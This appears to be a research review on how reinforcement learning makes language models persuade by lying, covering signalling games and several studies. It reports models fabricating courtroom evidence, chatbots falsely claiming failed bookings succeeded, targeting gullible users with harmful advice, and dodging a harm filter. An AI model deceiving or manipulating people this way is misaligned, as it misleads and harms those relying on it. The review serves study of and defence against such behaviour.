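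The two studies probably disagree because they treat messages that fall out of use differently. Calvano and colleagues' receiver keeps recalculating what such a message would mean and always concludes that it indicates the average state, which gives some senders an incentive to use it. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learns a response to each message from experience, and as experimentation fades, it can keep a response that gives no sender an incentive to use the message. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the sender more messages than it needed, the sender learned to avoid the extra ones.

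Neither study found lasting full honesty when interests clearly differed. Both use very small games, while a language model starts with a rich vocabulary that its listeners already understand. Condorelli and Furlan's learners also reveal less information than people typically do in laboratory versions of the game.

### An algorithm for learned persuasion

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to train a speaker whom a learning listener would have reason to heed. Their simplest test closely resembles the courtroom example. A professor writes letters for students, and a company decides whom to hire. One third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. If the company ignores the letters, it hires nobody. If the letters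 are honest, it hires only the strong students. A professor who commits to a policy in advance would also recommend half of the weak students, and so place two thirds of the total.

Standard policy-gradient methods change a network's parameters so that messages that earned more become likelier. Lin and colleagues add a second term. In the one-step case, their signalling gradient is proportional to the average of

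W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(σ | s) + ∇ log π(a | σ)].

Here φ is the speaker's probability of sending signal σ in state s, π is the listener's probability of responding with action a, and W is the speaker's expected reward from that action in that state. ∇ is the effect of a small change in the speaker's parameters. The first term makes successful signals more likely. The second term measures how changing the signal, which is an input to the listener's network, changes the listener's action. The speaker needs access to the listener's network during training to calculate this second term.

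The signalling gradient didn't help in the letters game. With either method, the company ended up ignoring the letters, the worst outcome for both sides. This fits the analysis of the judge who keeps up with the policy. The second term accounts for how the listener responds now, but not for how it would change its behaviour once it learned the letters were less reliable. Lin and colleagues left that longer chain of effects to future work.

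What did help was an obedience constraint, which requires that the listener never lose by following a recommendation. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [w(s, a) − w(s, a′)] ≥ 0,

where w is the listener's payoff and the sum runs over all states. In the courtroom, the constraint on recommending a conviction is 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0 if the prosecutor accuses every guilty defendant. That limits x to 3/7. Whenever the speaker violates the constraint, an extra term in its update pushes it back. The constraint thus supplies the information that a speaker can't get from its own rewards, namely how far it can go before the listener stops paying attention.

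With the constraint, both the standard method and the signalling gradient reached the professor's best outcome. The signalling gradient helped in a harder test, where the sender tries to steer a receiver across a map towards one apple while the receiver looks for another.

Lin and colleagues had to loosen the usual form of the constraint. When a speaker recommends actions, the listener can only obey or ignore each recommendation, and early in training most recommendations are bad enough to destroy trust. The extended constraint applies to signals that need not recommend an action. It requires that the listener do at least as well by responding to the signal it received as by responding as if it had received another.

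They measure honesty as how often the speaker sends signal 1 for strong students minus how often it does so for weak ones. This difference is 1 if the signal always separates the two groups and 0 if it carries no information about them. It is 1/2 under the professor's best rule and 4/7 under the prosecutor's. Requiring that the listener gain by some margin, rather than merely not lose, made the speaker more honest. In the courtroom example, replacing the 0 in the constraint with 0.1 would lower x to 2/7 and the prosecutor's payoff to 0.50, and raise the honesty measure to 5/7.

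This measures how much the signals reveal, not how many are lies. Signal 1 came to stand for strong students in some training runs and weak students in others, and the company understood it either way.

### Do fixed weights count as a promise?

A human prosecutor who has promised to follow the 3/7 rule is tempted to break it, but a deployed model with fixed weights keeps following its rule, including the random part, because the weights determine the probability of each message in each situation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists frozen weights as the machine learning counterpart of a credible commitment, but adds that a leader that can be retrained is not committed. An operator can also change a model's behaviour by giving it new instructions, without changing the weights.

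The prosecutor can tolerate some risk of retraining, as in the case where the prosecutor sometimes dictated the laboratory's reports. If the replacement policy would always say "guilty", the prosecutor can still earn 0.60 as long as the judge puts the chance of replacement at no more than 3/7 and the published policy is honest enough to offset the replacement's false "guilty" reports.

The harder condition is that the listener must know the policy. *Information Bargaining*, by Lin and colleagues, divides commitment into three parts: the speaker has a rule in advance, the speaker follows it, and the listener knows what it is. Fixed weights supply only the first two. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) likewise treats a rule the listener can't see and a rule nobody can enforce as two separate departures from Bayesian persuasion. If listeners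 can't see the policy, the developer is in the position of a cheap talker, since it can release a model that accuses everybody and describe it as restrained.

Listeners may be able to work out the sender's policy from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who learns the policy over many rounds. The receiver has to learn which messages go with which states, so seeing the messages alone is not enough. In the courtroom, the judge would have to find out afterwards who was guilty.

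A speaker in this position has a reason to be more honest than under the 3/7 rule. Suppose each judge has seen how 100 past accusations turned out and convicts only if at least 50 were correct. Under the 3/7 rule, exactly half of all accusations are correct, so nearly half of the judges will by chance have seen fewer than 50 correct ones, and the prosecutor's payoff falls to about 0.32. If the prosecutor accuses 21 innocent defendants instead of 30, 59 per cent of accusations are correct, which convinces nearly every judge and raises the payoff to about 0.50.

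Even a policy that is fixed and known is only as good as the rule it contains. Training leads to the 3/7 rule if the speaker's score reflects how listeners respond to whole policies, or if the developer imposes something like the obedience constraint. Training against a frozen, literal judge commits the model just as firmly, but to accusing everybody.

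## What language models learned from listeners' responses

Most tests of these ideas on language models train one model to persuade another whose weights stay fixed. Because training doesn't change the listener, theory predicts that lying will be rewarded if the listener accepts claims without checking them. How much lying helps the speaker should depend on what earns the reward and on which true things the speaker could say instead.

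Wei and colleagues ran the most detailed test, in a simulated courtroom. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) rewarded a model for changing another model's opinion on debate topics. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception in conversations such as a house sale, then trained a seller to mislead less. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came before all of these and rewarded chatbots based on their users' ratings.

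| Study | What earned the reward | Listener during training | Truths the speaker could use | Closest case in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Rise in a juror's belief in guilt | Frozen juror who expects all evidence to be true | A fixed list of evidence | Frozen listener who believes claims |
| El and Zou | Beating a rival message | Twenty frozen personas who see only the two messages | A product description, biography or news article | Frozen listeners, competing speakers |
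| Cheng and You | Movement towards "strongly support" | One frozen model | No fixed list | Frozen listener, sender with fixed motives |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Success, accurate beliefs, or both | Trusting buyer | Five facts about a house | Credulous listener, charge for misleading |
| Williams and colleagues | The user's rating | Simulated users, some easily swayed | Sound advice, or news of a failed booking | Credulous listeners the speaker can recognise |

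### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues took their cases from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a short account of the charge and a numbered list of evidence that only the prosecutor saw. They trained on 1,121 cases and tested on 100. The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and the juror was a larger model from the same family. The prosecutor made three arguments of about 500 words each, and after each one the juror gave a probability of guilt. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

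The prosecutor is instructed to be honest about what it presents. The juror is warned that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but is assured that whatever it reveals is true. The juror therefore expects verifiable disclosure, while nothing stops the prosecutor from making things up.

With a sceptical juror whose belief started at 0.1, a hundred training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

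In this count, an AI auditor marks a claim as fabricated only if it includes a specific detail, such as a named person, document, object, date or number, that appears nowhere in the evidence. The count excludes unjustified inferences and distortions of real evidence. Distortions are counted separately as misrepresentation, which also became more common. So did "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

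One case concerns two men accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the first argument, the juror put guilt at 0.45, voted to acquit, and said that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. In the second round, the trained prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place before 1913, when surveillance video did not exist. In its reasoning, which the juror doesn't see, the prosecutor starts from the juror's complaint and presents the new items as the missing proof.

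A Bayesian juror with a correct prior would never give such rewards. Its posteriors average to its prior, so when the reward is the change in belief, every rule for choosing messages, honest or not, earns zero on average. Honest evidence could have raised the average here, since the prior of 0.1 may have been too low for these cases, but the juror's belief in guilt after training, about 0.96, could be right on average only if about 96 in 100 defendants were guilty.

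When a prosecutor is rewarded for the juror's belief instead of the verdict, lies can also keep increasing the reward after the case is won. In a forgery trial, the juror's belief in guilt had already reached 0.92 before the third argument. The prosecutor still invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a sworn confession, and numbered them as if they continued the real list of evidence. A prosecutor rewarded for the conviction would probably have had nothing left to gain.

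### A juror who leans towards acquittal

A speaker may only need to leave out bad news when the listener is already inclined to do what the speaker wants, so lying should help the speaker most when the listener is inclined not to.

Suppose a prosecutor has five genuine pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of guilt, and could also invent a confession that multiplies the odds by ten. A juror who starts with a 0.5 probability of guilt reaches 0.97 on the genuine evidence, so the confession adds only about 0.03. A juror who starts at 0.1 reaches 0.78, and the confession adds 0.19.

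Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately against a neutral juror, who started at 0.5, and a stubborn one, who started at 0.1. After training, the model fabricated evidence in 73 per cent of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one.

This supports the prediction but is not a clean test of it, because the stubborn juror starts with a lower probability and is also instructed to update reluctantly, discount rhetoric and require overwhelming, corroborated proof. A juror who keeps asking for decisive proof gives the prosecutor a reason to invent some, whatever the juror's prior. A better test would change only the starting probability and include a juror who leaned towards conviction. It would also measure how much each fabrication raised the juror's belief, since the share of games with a fabrication measures only how often the model lied.

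### Does the model know that it is lying?

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games with the stubborn juror to see which arguments the reward favours. The auditor checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues consider 31 of these acceptable and 11 misconduct. They removed the average differences between cases, models and prompts, then correlated each strategy with the juror's final belief. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief, but so were some acceptable ones, including logical appeal.

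The correlations don't prove that the misconduct caused the belief, because a prosecutor who sees that the juror's belief in guilt is at 0.9 may be more likely to announce that guilt is over 90 per cent certain. The correlations do suggest that honest methods could also earn high rewards. Wei and colleagues conclude that training can strengthen whichever high-reward methods the model finds most easily.

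A fabricated claim is a lie in Sobel's sense whether or not the model recognises it as false. Wei and colleagues call it deception only if the model recognises it as false, and hallucination otherwise. To separate the two, they collected fabricated claims from each model before, during and after training, and asked each version whether the claims were true. In one form of the test, the model saw the evidence and the claim. In the other, it saw the conversation through the prosecutor's claim, followed by a question from the judge that it had to answer truthfully.

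Later fabrications were easier to recognise as false, which fits the surveillance video, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising them. The models also accepted more fabrications as true when playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the models produce some fabrications because they fail to recognise them as false.

The in-role results could also arise because the model has learned to tell the judge whatever helps a conviction, even when the judge asks whether its evidence is real. Its answers would then reveal little about whether it could recognise false evidence. The direct question is less open to this objection, but training might also have made the model more likely to endorse any incriminating statement.

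During persuasion training, Wei and colleagues also gave the model extra practice at telling fabricated claims from real evidence. Some of the false examples were real items with one detail changed, so that the model couldn't rely on length or style. It became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, yet the number of types of misconduct per game hardly changed. Failure to recognise false claims therefore can't be the main reason for the misconduct. The reward for persuasion hadn't changed, so the model had no more reason to avoid fabrications it could now identify.

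Williams and colleagues similarly trained chatbots on user ratings and let them write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbots almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They had not trained the chatbots on written reasoning, so the justifications must have developed as a side effect of training the replies.

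### Purchases, votes and likes

El and Zou found much smaller effects. Their models wrote pairs of messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and were told to stay faithful to the source. Twenty simulated readers, each with a short biography, chose between the two messages without seeing the source. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the readers' thoughts, and the resulting messages generally won more often. The table shows this second version's results for messages that an AI judge considered misleading (in sales) or that contained figures missing from the source (in the other two tasks).

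| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training | Relative change with a second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +77% |
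| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −3% |

Some of the false claims were minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source gave the toll as at least 78. El and Zou also counted populist language, which rose with both audiences, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

The paper concludes that competition for an audience consistently makes models less honest and less safe. The table supports a weaker conclusion. In the second row, the model's win rate rose by 5.9 points while misleading pitches became only 0.3 points more common. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, the increase would explain only a small part of the gain. The Llama model in the last row attracted more likes while inventing fewer figures. Most of the improvement must have come from something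 other than the false claims the judge flagged.

Several differences could explain why the Old Bailey prosecutors fabricated so much more. They went through a hundred rounds of reinforcement learning, while El and Zou's models were trained in one pass through a set of winning messages. The prosecutors' juror also named the evidence it wanted, and they could respond in the next round. Finally, a seller with a decent product has attractive true things to say, but a prosecutor whose juror demands a confession may have no true evidence that would satisfy it.

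Cheng and You trained a small Llama model to argue for claims from debate collections. The listener chose one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the speaker's reward depended only on that choice. They describe this setup as Bayesian persuasion, but the frozen listener never learns the speaker's policy and so can't treat it as a commitment.

In three-round arguments, training raised the average movement from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. With a single message, the average rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Gains were generally larger when the listener started with medium or high confidence in the claim. This is compatible with lies having the greatest advantage over honest arguments when listeners are hostile, because a listener can be hard to persuade overall and still be much easier to persuade with a false claim than with a true one.

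Cheng and You also used a model to classify the arguments and found that appeals to evidence, credibility and impact were the most common. They take this to mean that the speakers relied mainly on information. But the categories describe the kind of argument, not whether its evidence is real, so invented statistics would also count as evidence. With no fixed list of facts, as in the Old Bailey cases, it is hard to tell selective truth from lying.

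### When the speaker can recognise a credulous listener

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' ratings of its replies. In one task, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking system always returns an error, which the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. No true report would have pleased the user, and the user would discover the lie only after giving the rating.

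In another task, users ask for advice about problems such as drinking, gambling or a temptation to steal. Williams and colleagues made a small share of these users "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

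This is the mixed audience of credulous and sceptical judges, except that the speaker can tell them apart and so can lie to the credulous without risking the sceptics' trust. If a prosecutor could recognise the credulous judges and commit to a separate rule for each group, the prosecutor would gain 0.7 per credulous judge from being able to lie and lose nothing with the sceptics. The average gain would be 0.7 times the credulous share, which is positive however small that share is.

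The chatbot usually received a description of the user's character, and gameable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible. When Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions and gave both groups identical opening messages, the chatbot still learned to pick up clues from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of those with other users, whom it had misjudged.

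Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Averaging over ordinary users would also hide the behaviour.

Later studies have extended this work from ratings to beliefs, purchases and votes, but haven't tested targeting in the same way. El and Zou show the same pair of messages to all twenty readers, and Wei and colleagues train a separate prosecutor for each kind of juror. Wei and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which dishonesty learned in one setting spread to unrelated ones, and Wei and colleagues' own prosecutors, trained only on criminal trials, also invented more facts when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice.

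### Instructions, examples and filters

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what it may not do. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 that count as misconduct. These instructions reduced the number of types of misconduct per game by 6.2 per cent for the smaller model and 13.8 per cent for the larger one, before persuasion training.

They also fine-tuned the models on 614 transcripts that the auditor had judged free of misconduct. Fine-tuning on a model's own transcripts cut misconduct by 19.2 per cent for the smaller model and 27.2 per cent for the larger. Fine-tuning on transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cut it by 45.1 and 16.4 per cent, respectively. Misconduct soon returned under both approaches once training for belief shift began, although the models fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts still did somewhat better than models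 without this fine-tuning.

In one transcript, the prosecutor lists the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and promises to make no false claims. But it then invents a letter from the victim's secretary, dated 1 November 1849, and describes that date as a week before the assault, which took place on 3 November.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that honesty instructions had mixed effects on house sellers. On their scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more deceptive, one model's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 with the instruction, while another's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

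Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data instead. A second model read the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful, even if the user had rated them highly. In the booking task, this could stop the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to hide the failure by discouraging users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This still earned better ratings than admitting the error, and the filter often missed it.

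### A charge for each type of misconduct

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct that the auditor found in a game, and trained the models for 200 steps. Misconduct fell by 56.7 per cent for the smaller model and 55.3 per cent for the larger one. When they fine-tuned the models on clean transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini before this training, misconduct fell by 72.1 and 60.5 per cent. The belief shift still improved, by 31.0 and 48.5 per cent, and the models' balance between persuasion and misconduct was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same test.

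These results roughly indicate how much the misconduct added. If the improvements are relative to the original shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the penalised models reached about 0.64 and 0.55. Without the penalty both reached 0.86, so unrestricted argument added another 0.22 and 0.31. The true gain from lying might be larger, because the penalised models still broke some rules, or smaller, because they may not have found the best honest arguments.

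The auditor records only whether each type of misconduct occurred during the game, so the 0.3 penalty for fabrication applies only once. A fine on every false accusation discourages each one separately, but under this penalty, a prosecutor who has decided to fabricate at all might as well do so in every argument.

If honest evidence would raise the juror's belief in guilt to 0.8, fabrication can add at most 0.2, which is less than the penalty of 0.3. If honest evidence would raise it only to 0.5, fabricating enough to reach 0.95 adds 0.45, which is more than the penalty. The penalty should therefore deter lies mainly in strong cases and leave them in weak ones, where the defendant is more likely to be innocent. It also favours one very effective type of misconduct over several mediocre ones, which may help explain why coercive tactics declined more than false and distorted evidence did.

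The auditor already lists every fabricated claim, so a penalty for each one would be easy to add. At 0.05 per claim, six fabrications would still bring a penalty of 0.3, but leaving one out would reduce it by 0.05. The main measure of success would also need to change, because it counts types of misconduct per game, so one invented witness counts the same as six.

A penalised prosecutor can still mislead by omission. In the case of the sailor's clothes, the penalised model used real evidence and brought the juror's belief in guilt to 0.35 after the first argument and 0.82 after the second, when the juror voted to convict. But neither argument mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified that she herself carried the bag into her room. Leaving out such evidence isn't one of the 11 forbidden types, so the penalty moves the model from lying towards telling only part of the truth.

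### A reward for leaving accurate beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues penalise the effect on the listener instead of particular tactics. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the speaker's turns,

where the distance is the sum of the errors in the listener's beliefs about each fact. In their example, a house has a garage and a basement but is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy area. Suppose a buyer starts at even odds on all five features, believes whatever the seller says and draws no conclusion from silence.

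| What the seller says | Distance after | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about all five features | 0 | −2.5 |
| Only that it has a garage and a basement | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0 |
| That it has all five attractive features | 3.0 | +0.5 |

Staying silent about the three faults gets a lower score than lying about them but a higher score than admitting them. Rewarding the seller for a low score therefore gives it a reason to volunteer bad news, while penalizing only false statements would not. A score below zero doesn't rule out deception, however, because the seller in the second row gets a negative score while hiding every fault. Sobel avoids this problem by comparing each message with the best alternative instead of with the listener's starting beliefs.

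The measure also matched human judgement fairly well. Twenty people rated 60 conversations, and its correlation with their ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

In the house sale, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.49 for deception. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate beliefs lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.11. Abdulhai and colleagues call the loss in task performance insignificant, but the average task reward was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the standard model. Results varied widely between conversations, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations gave a deception score of 0.25 and a task reward of 0.52, which may be a better compromise if nobody later trains the model for sales alone.

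They also trained a model for task success only. Its deception score barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44, but its task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the training failed at its own objective. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a successful seller would learn, and so weak evidence against the Old Bailey results.

Llama models that had been instruction-tuned, which includes ordinary training on human approval, were more deceptive as house sellers and less deceptive as nutritionists than models without this training. For the larger Llama model, the deception score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 as a seller and fell from 0.52 to 0.33 as a nutritionist. One possible reason is that a nutritionist who wants the patient to adopt methods that work has less to hide than a seller with a noisy house. But instruction tuning also changes much else, including how well a model can play a seller at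 all.

### How much depends on simulated listeners?

None of these studies trained on the responses of real people. Critics can fairly object that lying was rewarded because the researchers built listeners that would believe the lies. The objection applies especially to the Old Bailey juror, which was told to treat the evidence as genuine. In a real trial, someone would ask to see the confession, and the juror would also hear from the defence.

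The results depend on the listener. Over three rounds, Cheng and You's untrained speaker moved one listener model by 0.21 points and another by 1.34. Training added only 0.17 points with the first. When El and Zou repeated their experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, location and income, the average increase in invented election figures disappeared. How often a model lies after training therefore can't be generalized from one audience to another.

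Some evidence suggests that the findings aren't peculiar to one simulated listener. Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutors on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a juror from another developer, and the remedies performed much the same relative to one another. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts and found that the simulated listener's opinions shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. Human shoppers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, but so few of those pitches were misleading that this provides little evidence about whether lies work on people.

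A separate problem is that the Old Bailey study used the same AI model as juror and auditor, and that model both set the penalty and measured whether the penalty worked. A prosecutor might have learned to write fabrications that this model doesn't detect. Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts, some from penalised models, and the students agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts. That is reassuring, but the students saw the auditor's answers first, which may have influenced theirs.

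Auditor error probably doesn't explain the rise from one fabrication to six, because the same auditor made both counts and the inventions in the published transcripts are obvious. The juror's trust is a more serious limitation, but the result is still realistic as an account of training. A developer who trains a persuasive model on simulated customers also chooses how suspicious they are, and can easily choose ones who can't check what the model tells them.

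The effect of model size is also an open question. The trained speakers whose size is public had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models. Wei and colleagues point to a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, got better prices from suppliers through misconduct in negotiations. The test shows that stronger models can behave this way, but not that persuasion training caused the behavior.

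In all five studies, the listener stayed the same while the speaker changed. The most informative missing experiment would let the juror learn by finding out, after each batch of cases, which evidence had been real. Theory predicts that invented confessions would soon stop persuading it, and that genuine ones would also become much less persuasive.

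## How people and models respond to false claims

The simulated jurors in the Old Bailey study rewarded invented evidence because they believed it. Real people might be harder to fool, or might care so little about evidence that inventing it is pointless. In the largest test so far, British adults discussed politics with chatbots.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their final ratings with a control group's. An AI system with web search checked the 466,769 factual claims the models made and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional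 fact-checkers.

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, much as El and Zou did with winning messages. In the other, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This method uses an outcome-only reward to choose replies, without changing the chatbot's weights.

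| Change to the chatbot | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The gain in the second row is too small to distinguish from zero. The third row compares two releases of the same model that OpenAI trained differently, for unknown reasons, so it shows only that persuasiveness and inaccuracy rose together.

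The most effective prompt asked for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with the others. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56 and 70 per cent in one experiment, and 72 and 82 per cent in another. The prompt didn't ask the models to lie, but GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation to more than 25, and it may have run out of true ones that it could recall.

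### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the false claims might cause the extra persuasion or might be a by-product of making more claims. They favour the second explanation for two reasons.

When one Llama model was told to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasiveness fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be chance. This is a weak test because the increase amounts to only half an inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The estimate of persuasiveness is uncertain by about a point either way, so the experiment could have detected an advantage only if a false claim added about two points more than the true claim it replaced, whereas an average claim added about 0.3 points in total.

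They also tested whether, across all the experimental conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. None of the three experiments showed a significant effect. But this analysis compares making a false claim with making a true one, rather than with saying nothing. If true and false claims persuade equally well, a speaker who has run out of true claims still gains by inventing more. The number of inaccurate claims also tends to rise with the total number of claims, which makes their effects hard to separate.

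In the most persuasive conditions, the models shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. If each inaccurate claim added 0.3 points, together they would account for roughly 2 of the 15.9 points. The true contribution could be larger or smaller, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts that also differ in other ways.

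*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives further evidence that listeners respond to false claims much as they do to true ones. In its experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which would be surprising if listeners had ignored the false ones.

So these listeners were credulous in the sense that a claim's truth made no measurable difference to them, but they gave each claim very little weight. Many true facts support most political positions, so a well-informed speaker has little need to lie to such an audience, like the prosecutor with ten genuine pieces of evidence.

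### Conspiracy theories, with lies and without

False positions are harder to defend honestly than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 American adults in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating its probability between 25 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

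In most versions the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. In one, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model and instruction | Belief after arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 | 27% | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | +11.9 | 23% | −12.9 |
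| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | 6% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to lie | +23.2 | 41% | −17.1 |
| Grok 4, free to lie | +20.9 | 82% | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to lie | +16.1 | 89% | −25.3 |

The second and third rows provide the closest thing to a test of how lying and selective truth compare in their effect on people. Telling the model to be truthful cut the increase in belief by more than half when it argued for the theory, but made little difference when it argued against it.

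Part of that drop came from conversations in which the model did not defend the theory. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to defend the theory truthfully, it made no attempt to, and often argued against the theory while reviewing the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did defend the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64 per cent of its effect when free to lie. V(true) is therefore about 7.6 and V(any) about 11.9, so lying gained the speaker roughly 4 points.

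That estimate could be too high or too low. The model may have been more willing to argue for the theories that had the best genuine evidence, in which case 7.6 points overstates how much true claims could raise belief in the others. But the instruction asked for logical as well as factual accuracy, so it probably discouraged some misleading uses of true facts. A speaker who only had to avoid falsehoods might have been more persuasive. Among conversations with the standard model that was free to lie, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. This suggests that the instruction weakened the arguments partly for reasons other than accuracy, perhaps by making them more cautious. Costello and colleagues also recruited the participants for each experiment separately and did not preregister the truthful version.

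Even so, the result qualifies the by-product explanation. The number of checkable claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, so a lack of claims does not explain why the truthful model was less persuasive. Its true claims in favour of a mostly false theory were probably weaker than the false ones it could have made up.

Models that lied more were not always more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. A fourth, GPT-5.2, defended the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

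### How credulous were these people?

The study randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, so a Bayesian listener who knew this would learn nothing from which side it took and would respond only to the quality of its arguments. The participants did not know this, although the consent form warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. With the original GPT-4o, their beliefs moved about as far towards the theory when the model argued for it as away from it when the model argued against it. They also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was misleading them, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after those conversations.

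But few participants fully believed the model. In the first experiment, the average participant started at 55 and would have had to rise 45 points to become certain. The average rise was 13.6 points, and only 7 per cent of participants rose by 40 or more. Large changes would have been more common if a few people had believed the model completely and many had not moved at all. Most people seem to have partly believed it, so a panel that mixes credulous and Bayesian judges represents them poorly.

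People also changed their minds when someone exposed the lies. After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information, and had a second AI rebut its claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that the damage was reversible, but not that people could have found the lies themselves, because they were again believing what an AI told them.

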